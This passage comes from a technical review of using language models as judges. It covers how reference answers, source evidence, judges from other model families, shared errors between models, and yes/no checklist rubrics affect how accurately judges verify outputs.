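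| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences caught | Correct sentences rejected | Share of complaints that were justified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 54.4% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 53.5% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 73.9% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 57.9% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised the share of complaints that were justified by 19.5 percentage points. Adding the reference removed 16 of those points, even though the reference was correct and the judge still had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this.

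On questions with a single answer, the reference instead made the judge more accurate. The same judge assessed a correct and a wrong answer to each of 500 questions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a reference answer nor a supporting text, 0.852 with the text alone and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Giving it both raised balanced accuracy by 0.051 over the text alone.

The score of 0.645 is a rather weak baseline, because that judge could see the question, and hiding the question raised its balanced accuracy by 0.145. With the question visible, the judge may have been comparing each answer with its own guess. Some of the reference's advantage is also automatic, since a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference and is easy to accept. But the reference helped with wrong answers too, raising the share caught from 85% with the supporting text to 88%.

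### Why the number of acceptable answers matters

If a question has one correct answer, anything that differs in meaning from the reference is wrong. If it has many, a difference shows very little. Suppose there are *m* acceptable answers, all equally common, and a judge rejects everything that doesn't match a single reference. Its false rejection rate is

$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{m},$$

which is zero for one acceptable answer, 50% for two and 90% for ten. Real judges are less rigid than this, but a news article has a very large number of acceptable summaries. If the reference leaves out a fact, a judge that looks for support there may reject a true sentence about that fact.

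A better comparison can match the two physics equations because they mean the same thing. Two good summaries that select different facts differ in meaning, so even a perfect comparison would not match them. Listing several references helps when there are few acceptable answers, but nobody can list every good summary.

Each of these results comes from a single dataset, although Kumar and colleagues ran both experiments three times with nearly the same outcome. The single-answer experiment was exploratory, but they wrote down their predictions for the summaries in advance. Of the 81 predictions they tested overall, 50 went in the expected direction and 32 met the numerical threshold they had set.

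Their other experiments suggest how to supply a source when one exists. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as with all of it, but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors. A wrong source was worse than none, as false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer when the judge was given another question's passages.

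### Revising work on a judge's advice

Missing evidence does more harm when a system acts on the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own outputs after reading a judge's report, then scored the revisions without using a judge. For comparison, they also tested revisions made with only an instruction to revise, and revisions made with a perfect report based on the known answer or an exact check of the requirements.

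| | Requirements met in written instructions | Factual questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a report from a judge without the evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After a report from a judge with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After an instruction to revise, with no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

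On the written instructions, advice from the judge without the evidence led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that they had already met. The judge had wrongly flagged the requirement in 185 of those 331 cases, and the rest were side effects of other edits. On a smaller sample, three rounds of this advice lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 68%.

This was a severe test because the judge saw neither the instructions nor the arithmetic problems. For the factual questions, the judge saw the question but not the supporting text, which is closer to normal use. When the judge saw the user's request without the specific requirements, its advice still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. The loss on arithmetic was small enough to be due to chance.

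Seeing the evidence was not always enough either. Gemini gave poor advice on arithmetic even when it could see the problems, and the models broke more correct solutions than they fixed wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the results on all three tasks when it had the evidence and made them worse when it didn't. For the factual questions and arithmetic, the perfect report only identified wrong answers, which a comparison with a reference can also do. This was enough to improve the results, and the models never changed a correct answer because the report never marked one as wrong.

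### When references help with open-ended work

References can also help judges on open-ended tasks, not only on questions with short answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (February 2026), Shi, Liu and colleagues asked 11 open models which of two responses better followed an instruction, and compared their choices with people's. The models agreed with people 72.3% of the time using a standard prompt without a reference, and 79.1% using a new prompt with a reference written by GPT-4o.

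Most of the 6.8-point gain came from supplying a reference together with instructions to check facts against it and compare how well each response matched it. A version of the new prompt that told judges how to assess a response but gave them no reference scored 73.7%. An older prompt that supplied the same references with less guidance on using them scored 74.0%.

Weak judges gained the most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. This makes sense if the reference gives a judge knowledge it lacks. Part of the weak judges' gain came from the better prompt, since Llama 3 8B scored 72.3% with it and no reference.

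The most important difference from the news experiment is probably the question the judge had to answer. Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to find errors, so any sentence missing from the reference could lead to a false rejection. Shi and colleagues asked it to choose between two responses. Both may differ from the reference, but the worse one will often differ more, so a judge that picks the closer response can be right even when *m* in the formula above is large, whereas a judge that requires a match fails.

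The use of summaries doesn't fully explain the difference, because one of the five datasets in Shi and colleagues' study consists of summaries, and references raised the judges' agreement with people on it from 71.0% to 74.5%. References also helped the judges in that study score one response at a time, so choosing between two can't be the whole explanation either. But a score rates quality on a scale, so a response can score well without matching the reference in every detail. Nobody has yet run both kinds of test with the same judges on the same outputs, which would show how much each difference matters.

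References also helped with training. Shi and colleagues had two small models choose between their own responses, then trained them to produce more of the preferred kind. On two chatbot benchmarks, the models that had used references while judging scored 2 to 6 points higher than those that had not. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the 60,000 references for about $40. Like Gureja and colleagues' comparison of code filters, this experiment measured the trained models' performance, not the accuracy of the judges' verdicts.

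### When the reference is wrong

A reference can itself contain an error, just as a software test can expect the wrong result. Suppose a share *w* of references is wrong, spread evenly across correct and wrong outputs, and the verifier follows them strictly. It will reject the correct outputs for those questions. It will also accept a wrong output if it makes the same mistake as the reference. If *s* is the share of wrong outputs to those questions that do so, the two error rates are

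$$r = w, \qquad a = ws.$$

With 10% of references wrong and *s* equal to 30%, the verifier rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 3% of wrong ones.

An error rate of 10% is plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of maths solutions, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database questions had annotation errors. In another study, researchers tried to collect wrong answers from a model, but 16.4% of the answers they collected were correct. Some reference answers were incomplete, and some comparisons missed an equivalent answer.

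Checking every reference by hand takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with questions on which several capable models agree with one another but disagree with the reference. The models may share a mistake, so a person should decide which answer is right. It also helps to record when each reference was written, because some answers, such as the name of a country's president, can go out of date.

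### When the judge prefers its own knowledge

A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. The judges had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, even when the reference was wrong. For example, if the correct answer to a question about a goalkeeper is Gianluigi Buffon but the reference gives Jens Lehmann, a response naming Lehmann should pass.

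On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random replacements of the same type, which is about chance. The judges' main error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. Plausible replacements lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. Larger models were not reliably better, but GPT-5, the newest judge in the study, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

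Lee and colleagues give good evidence that the judges' own knowledge caused the failures. When the replacement reference was an answer the judge believed, almost all the loss disappeared. The judges also followed replacement references more often on questions about fast-changing facts, where they probably had weaker beliefs. This is somewhat reassuring, because those are the questions where a correct reference is most likely to contradict what a model learned in training.

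Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random replacements, firmer instructions to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, but reduced it when the replacements were plausible.

In this experiment, a judge that ignored the reference was often right about the facts. Such a judge could catch wrong references, but it would also override correct ones when its own knowledge was out of date or mistaken, and the verdict wouldn't show which had happened. It is safer to have the judge follow the reference and report any disagreement separately, so that someone can check the reference. For short answers, a rule can accept exact matches before the judge sees them, which would prevent the most obvious false rejections.

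### When the judge writes its own reference

If no reference exists, a judge can solve the problem first, then compare the output with its own solution. Suppose a problem asks how many apples Leo has left if he starts with 20, gives half away, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The right answer is 17. A judge that works this out will reject an answer of 11, but one that mistakenly gets 11 will accept that answer and reject 17.

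The formulas for wrong references apply here too, with *w* now the judge's own error rate. A judge that solves 70% of the problems has a *w* of 30%, so if it follows its own answers strictly, it will reject about 30% of correct outputs. The false acceptance rate depends on how often the judge and the solver make the same mistake. If they are the same model, *s* may be high, and the self-written reference will then match the errors the check is meant to catch.

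Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this method with 11 judges on 21 tasks. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between tasks. They mostly used judges stronger than the solvers, so their results provide little evidence about a model that checks its own work.

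Self-written references did make it easier to predict which judges would do well. A model's ability to answer a question was only weakly correlated with its ability to judge someone else's answer under ordinary judging, but the correlation rose by 0.35 on average when the judge wrote its own reference. Someone without labelled verdicts could therefore choose a judge by how well it answers the questions. But the stronger correlation also means the judge is more likely to fail on questions it can't answer.

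In Shi and colleagues' tests of open-ended work, judges that wrote their own references agreed with people only slightly more often than judges given the standard prompt (73.3% compared with 72.3%). Kumar and colleagues tried something similar with long documents, asking the judge to restate the source before checking a summary against it. The restatements were mostly faithful, but the judge's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%.

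## Choosing a judge from another model family

A model that checks its own work is especially likely to repeat its mistakes, so many researchers use a different model as the judge, preferably from another developer.

There are two reasons to choose a judge from another model family. Models may favour text that resembles their own, and models with a common origin may make the same mistakes. Rewriting the output in another style should reduce the bias towards familiar text, but it won't help the judge catch a factual error that both models make.

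### Do models prefer their own text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Researchers have measured it in many ways since 2024, and Żatuchin (2026) reviews this work in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested three models on summaries and linked their preference for their own text to their ability to recognise it. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so the model can score that writing highly without recognising it.

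A judge may also choose its own answer because that answer is better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that this explained most of the self-preference of strong judges on tasks with checkable answers. When Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of equally good texts, eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other.

Żatuchin also re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. All five strongly preferred the model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

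Żatuchin then tested whether each model favoured its own descriptions by more than their general popularity would predict. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. The figures suggest that models share a general preference for model-written text. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin has an interest in the result because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the figures come from Laurito and colleagues' public data.

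If so, a judge from another family won't remove the bias when a model's work is compared with a person's. This may be relevant to Epoch AI's test of six leading models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of better human work from an earlier round, in which an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple graph and Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one for the same task. Since the comparison was with human work, the finding doesn't show whether the models would also have preferred their own output to another model's.

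Some evidence suggests that judges favour models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, though the effect was fairly strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak for GPT-4o. Nine of the 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models also showed a preference. In two studies that Żatuchin cites, judges favoured other models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard.

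In one of the older experiments, Tan and colleagues gave four models questions with two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, the models favoured passages they had written themselves by an extra 15 points, and passages from the same family had almost as large an advantage. It is hard to tell whether style caused this, because a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would give anyway. The models may have relied on these passages because the content matched their own answers, which would be a shared error rather than a preference for their own style.

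### Two wrong models, one wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The Helm models agreed 60% of the time.

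Kim and colleagues also estimated how much different features of a pair add to this agreement.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random choices | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both share a base architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
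| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

On HELM, two models' accuracy affects how many wrong answers they share far more than whether they have the same developer. Two very accurate models from different companies would typically share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same company or architecture matters more than this difference in accuracy.

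Kim and colleagues establish that more accurate models share more of their errors, but not why. One likely reason is that better models get the easy questions right, so the ones they miss mostly have an especially tempting wrong answer. A weak model that often guesses will spread its errors over all the wrong options. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models share errors, because two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

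Some overlaps in errors can't be predicted from the models' names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

To see how shared errors affect judging, Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key and marking other models against it. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

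The formula for self-written references gives a rough estimate of how often the judge will accept a wrong answer. If the judge gets 30% of questions wrong, and 60% of the solver's wrong answers to those questions match the judge's, the judge will accept 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of wrong answers. If the models chose at random among three wrong options, it would accept only 10%. The real rate would probably be above 18%, because questions the solver gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too.

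### How much does another family help?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, by Lu and colleagues, compares judges from the solver's own family with judges from other families. It covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks on maths, logic puzzles, science, common sense and general knowledge. Each judge read a problem and a solver's answer, reasoned about them, and declared the answer correct or incorrect. The solver was the judge itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

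The study's main measure is verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's own accuracy, which is 17.5 points for the judge in the running example. In the symbols used earlier, with *p* for the share of outputs the judge passes,

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b(1-r)}{p} - b = \frac{b(1-b)\,J}{p}.$$

The gain is zero if the judge can't tell right from wrong answers. Shared errors reduce the gain. If the judge in the example accepted 50% of wrong outputs instead of 30%, because it shared more of the solver's mistakes, the gain would fall to 10.8 points. If it accepted only 10%, the gain would be 25.5 points.

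Verifier gain describes what would happen with unlimited attempts, so Lu and colleagues compared it with the improvement from a limited number of real attempts. They let 12 of the smaller models try each problem up to ten times, stopping when the judge accepted an answer. Verifier gain predicted the improvement well, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

On average, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other families. Self-checking added almost nothing for the strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This would explain the small gain even if the models had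 no bias towards their own text.

But Lu and colleagues also found evidence of bias. They measured how closely two models' solutions resembled each other in wording and content. The judge accepted more wrong answers when the resemblance was greater, even when the solver and judge came from different families. Similar solutions may therefore be a better warning sign of bias than a shared developer.

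Gains also varied by task and were largest in maths and logic, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is easy to check without knowing how to solve the puzzle. Checking an answer about an obscure fact takes the same knowledge as giving one, so a judge from another family will help only if it knows the fact.

The study defines a family narrowly, which makes its results harder to apply. It counts a base model and its post-trained version (the same model after further training) as separate families. It also separates Qwen2.5 from Qwen3, although Alibaba developed both. Some "cross-family" pairs therefore have a common origin. If a common origin increases shared errors, the results would understate the benefit of a judge from another developer. The study also includes no closed models and none above 72 billion parameters, so it is weak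 evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### When the solver is strong

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, changing the solver's family often changes the solver's strength too. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, while the solvers it checks from other families include many weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to catch.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, show how large this effect can be. They used 15 models as both solvers and judges, on maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Alibaba developed both the judge and the stronger solver, so their shared family may partly explain the difference. But nearly all the judges accepted more errors from stronger solvers, including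 solvers from other developers.

Harder problems don't explain this result, because Zhou and colleagues compared error rates only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. Their examples suggest that the result comes from how the errors look. A weak solver's solution often contradicts itself, while a strong solver's may miss a case early on and then follow consistently from there to a wrong answer.

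In the running example, with the same base rate and false rejection rate, the gain would be 16.8 points at a false acceptance rate of 32% and 1.7 points at 83%. So some of the advantage that Lu and colleagues found for judges from other families may come from weaker solvers. A cleaner test would keep the solver the same and compare two equally capable judges, one from the solver's family and one from another.

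Zhou and colleagues found that models that solved problems better were generally better judges of answers, but this depended on the difficulty of the problem. On medium problems, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. Judges were also more likely to reject correct answers to hard problems, possibly because they compared those answers with their own wrong solutions.

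Zhou and colleagues then used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter solvers' answers. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B was greatest when a weak or middling solver worked on problems of medium difficulty. With Qwen2.5-72B as the solver, neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points, and the choice between them made little difference. The strongest 2026 models may catch errors that GPT-4o missed, but the systems they check have also improved.

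This can make it worthwhile to spend money on the judge instead of the solver. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference shrank to 2.5 points.

### A test in which another family did not help

The main evidence against choosing a judge by model family comes from Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*. They gave several verifiers the same 300 real claims, which fact-checkers had already assessed. For each claim, every verifier saw the same evidence, which in the main test mixed the fact-checkers' notes with passages about other claims. The verdict could be "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

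Besides single judges and a vote of five, they tested a procedure called a Tribunal. Two models look for quotations that support or refute the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are in the evidence. Another model, the auditor, reads each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to show. If the auditor's reading matches the original, fixed rules can turn the finding into a verdict. Otherwise the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information".

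| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five readings | 196 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 |
| Tribunal with Qwen 9B in every role | 164 |
| Qwen 9B, overruled by that Tribunal when it reached a verdict | 195 |

The smallest model was the best single judge. The larger Qwen model's definite verdicts were slightly more reliable (81% correct compared with 75%), but it answered "not enough information" much more often. For example, one claim named two men imprisoned for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the prison sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B model and Gemma said there was not enough information.

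Pavlíček and colleagues expected an auditor from another family to make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the judge's. They tested this by comparing a Qwen 27B auditor with a Gemma auditor, using Qwen 27B to find the quotations in both cases. They then looked at claims on which the Qwen 27B judge had been wrong and the Tribunal had reached a verdict. The Tribunal was also wrong on 24 of 52 such claims (46%) with the Qwen auditor and on 32 of 59 (54%) with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that using another family helped.

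The single judges show why. Pavlíček and colleagues measured their shared errors with error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge is right. The observed agreement $p_o$ is now the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong. If the judges have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

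Qwen 27B and Gemma were each right on just over half the claims, so $p_e$ was about 50%. But they were both right or both wrong on about 89% of the claims, which gives a κ of 0.78. For the two sizes of Qwen, κ was only 0.52. Qwen 27B and Gemma together were therefore worth about 1.1 independent judges, and the two Qwen models about 1.3.

Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Much of this overlap probably comes from similar strictness, since each correctly identified only 44 of the 105 supported claims. Two judges can therefore share errors without having learned the same falsehoods, and adjusting the prompt might reduce the overlap more than changing the developer would. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, pairs from the same developer shared only slightly more errors than other pairs, which also suggests that changing the developer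 has a limited effect.

The most useful combination in the fact-checking study used two models from the same family, with Qwen 27B finding the quotations and Qwen 9B auditing them. This Tribunal's errors overlapped least with those of the Qwen 27B judge (κ of 0.34), and letting it overrule that judge raised correct verdicts from 156 to 186. But Qwen 9B alone had also reached 186, at a much lower cost. Adding a verifier that makes different errors can therefore help a weak judge a great deal and still work no better than replacing the judge.

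These results come from one dataset and from compressed models with their reasoning mode turned off. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts on the 9B model, which may have favoured it. They tested whether two verifiers make the same mistakes, while Lu and colleagues tested whether a verifier accepts a solver's mistakes. The judges were also given the evidence. Family may matter more when a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, because models with different training could know different facts.

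### Choosing by measured errors

Knowing who developed each model helps in listing candidate judges, but the choice between them should be based on how well they judge labelled outputs. The list should include judges from several families and at least one model of a different size from the solver's own family. Every candidate should judge the same outputs, and the incorrect outputs should come from the solver that the judge will check in practice, because a judge tested on a weaker solver's mistakes may look much better than it is.

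If the judge will work alone, the errors it shares with the solver don't need a separate measure. When both make the same mistake, the judge passes a wrong output, so the false acceptance rate already includes these cases. The best candidate is the one whose rates of false acceptance and false rejection best suit the job, whoever developed it.

A judge that will work alongside an existing one needs a further test, because its own error rates don't show whether it catches what the other judge misses. Suppose that, in the running example of 1,000 outputs, an output passes only if two judges both accept it. The existing judge accepts 90 of the 300 wrong outputs. Candidate A accepts 60 wrong outputs, and the existing judge also accepts 54 of them. Candidate B accepts 90 wrong outputs, but the existing judge accepts only 30 of them. Each candidate also rejects 70 correct outputs. The existing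 judge already rejects 50 of those that A rejects and 10 of those that B rejects.

| | Existing judge alone | With candidate A | With candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 300 | 90 | 54 | 30 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 700 | 70 | 90 | 130 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 12.5% | 8.1% | 5.0% |

Candidate B is the worse judge on its own but the better one to add to the existing judge if false acceptances do the most harm. Adding it also causes more false rejections, because its mistakes on correct outputs overlap less with the existing judge's. Error consistency can help narrow down a long list of candidates, but it combines both kinds of overlap in one number, so the final choice should depend on the two counts in the table.

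This test needs more labelled errors than a test of a single judge. Of 50 wrong outputs, the existing judge would accept only about 15, which is too few to reveal any but very large differences between candidates. Collecting more of the outputs that the existing judge wrongly accepts would help, as long as the overall error rates still come from a representative sample.

If the verdicts will rank several models, the test should measure the judge's error rates separately for each model. Kim and colleagues recommend this because a judge can score weaker models and models from its own family too high. The judge also shouldn't see who wrote an output. Chae and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, found that labelling a text as the judge's own can change its score.

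The choice of judge also needs to be reconsidered whenever the solver improves, because the mistakes a stronger solver still makes may be the ones the same judge is least able to catch.

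## Splitting the judgement into yes/no checks

A judge asked "Is this a good report?" has to decide what a good report contains, whichever model family it comes from. A checklist specifies this in advance as yes/no questions, and a rule turns the answers into a verdict.

Two early methods, TICK and CheckEval, had models break an evaluation into yes/no questions. The approach is now common for work with no single correct answer. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. Developers also use checklists to compute rewards in training. Researchers often call a checklist, or any other written grading standard, a rubric.

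### From a vague question to six checks

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, studied judges that grade reports by an AI security agent. In one case, the agent has inspected a company's cloud storage. The judge sees the agent's report and an inventory of the true settings. According to the inventory, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off for the account that holds it. A second folder is public on purpose because it contains only website files. The backup account is private.

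"Is this a correct report?" is too vague for this job. When Asgari and colleagues asked a similar question, all three of their judges passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that left out a finding. The question included no instruction to look for omissions.

A checklist starts with a list of what a correct report must and must not contain. The six checks below paraphrase those Asgari and colleagues wrote by hand.

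| | Check |
|---|---|
| Must contain | 1. Does the report identify the public payroll folder as an exposure of sensitive data? |
| | 2. Does it place that folder in the right account? |
| | 3. Does it point out that logging is off for that account? |
| Must not contain | 4. Is it free of exposures that don't exist? |
| | 5. Does it treat the public website folder as normal? |
| | 6. Is it free of attack scenarios that the inventory doesn't support? |

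The judge can answer all six checks from the report and the inventory. It couldn't answer "Would the security team find this useful?" that way, because the inventory has no information about the team. A check that a script can decide, such as a word limit, should be code instead.

Some tasks need other kinds of check. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) grades answers to unresolved biomedical questions, such as whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The checklist for that question requires the answer to mention a particular biological mechanism, acknowledge that no such therapy has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid claiming that one works. Other checks require real evidence for a claim. A model drafts five to eight checks for each question, and Jeong freezes them before any grading, so every answer to a question faces the same standard.

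"Yes" should always mean that the output is good on that point. Otherwise, a judge can reason correctly and still mark the wrong answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes this happening with a HealthBench criterion that passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, then marked the criterion as met. A check should also state which answer to give when it doesn't apply, and it should ask about only one thing. Joining three requirements with "and" makes a checklist look shorter, but a "no" then doesn't show which requirement the output failed.

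Short examples inside a check help a little. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions. Adding examples raised judges' agreement with human graders by 1 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and examples lowered it by 15 to 22 points. The expansion seems to be the problem, because agreement with people hardly changed when Han and Kim had a model rewrite grading standards without adding anything new.

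### How the answers combine

The simplest rule passes an output only if every answer is Yes. Suppose that check *i* wrongly fails a share $r_i$ of correct outputs, and that these mistakes are independent. With *k* checks, the false rejection rate of the whole checklist is

$$r = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-r_i).$$

If each check passes 97% of correct outputs and the checks make mistakes independently, six checks together pass 0.97⁶ = 83% of correct outputs and twelve pass only 0.97¹² = 69%. If the checks tend to make mistakes on the same outputs, together they reject fewer correct outputs. In the security study, the mistakes behaved almost as if they were independent, and multiplying the individual checks' pass rates predicted the overall rate to within two percentage points.

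One remedy is to allow a single No.

| Checks, each passing 97% of correct outputs | All must pass | One No allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 99% |
| 12 | 69% | 95% |

Allowing one No can matter more than any rewording. In Asgari and colleagues' study, one model-written checklist passed 5.6% of correct reports, and allowing one No raised that to 69.4%. But the rule is dangerous when each check tests for a different fault. In the storage case, the six handwritten checks caught five flawed reports, four of which failed only one check and would have passed if one No had been allowed.

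A weighted sum lets some checks count for more. If $v_i$ is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and $w_i$ is the weight of check *i*, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Jeong uses weights from 1 to 3, gives half credit for partly meeting a check, and counts a question as solved if the score is at least 0.5. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults, and divide the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights.

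Weighted sums suit rankings better than acceptance decisions, because strengths can offset a serious fault. Suppose the six storage checks have weights of 3, 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2. A report that invents a public folder but passes every other check loses 3 of 14 points and scores 79%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about their own scores, where 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or just a lack of polish.

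A better acceptance rule is to mark some checks as critical, require a Yes to all of those, and use the rest only for a quality score. If four of the twelve checks in the example are critical, 89% of correct outputs pass instead of 69%. However, an output with faults only in what the other eight checks cover also passes, so a check should be critical if failing it would by itself make the output unacceptable.

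### What the checks ask for

Checklists differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one works and another doesn't. Asgari and colleagues separately varied the content, number and presentation of the checks, and the judge. They built 12 artificial cloud environments and wrote 24 correct reports and 48 with one flaw each: a missed finding, an invented one, a finding on the wrong resource or an exaggerated impact.

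For each environment, they wrote six checks by hand and had Claude Opus 5.5 write twelve from the inventory. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the checks as a yes/no list, as one paragraph to apply as a whole, or as points to score from 1 to 5. In the scored version, a report needed at least 4 on every point to pass.

| Checks | Presentation | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
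|---|---|---|---|
| Six handwritten | Yes/no list | 96% | 100% |
| | Paragraph | 98% | 100% |
| | Scores from 1 to 5 | 96% | 100% |
| Twelve model-written | Yes/no list | 4% | 100% |
| | Paragraph | 4% | 100% |
| | Scores from 1 to 5 | 8% | 100% |

Presentation and the choice of judge hardly mattered. With the yes/no lists, all three Claude models passed 96% to 100% of correct reports when the checks were handwritten, but only 0% to 4% when a model wrote them.

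The model-written checks failed correct reports because they required things that weren't part of the task. In the storage case, they required the report to recommend closing the payroll folder and to mention minor gaps such as missing resource locks. The effect of adding checks depended on what they required. Going from two handwritten checks to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100% without failing any more correct ones. Even with just the four most important model-written checks, only 21% of correct reports passed.

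The handwritten checks had an advantage in this comparison, because their author knew which flaws the reports contained. When a later version of the test added a real weakness that the author hadn't planned for, the handwritten checks caught none of the 12 reports that omitted it. Opus had to infer what a correct report needed, because it wasn't told that recommendations were optional. The experiment shows that the yes/no form doesn't make up for wrong requirements in a checklist, and that a good standard works about as well in a paragraph. Because the author and Opus had different information, it doesn't show that people always write better checks than models.

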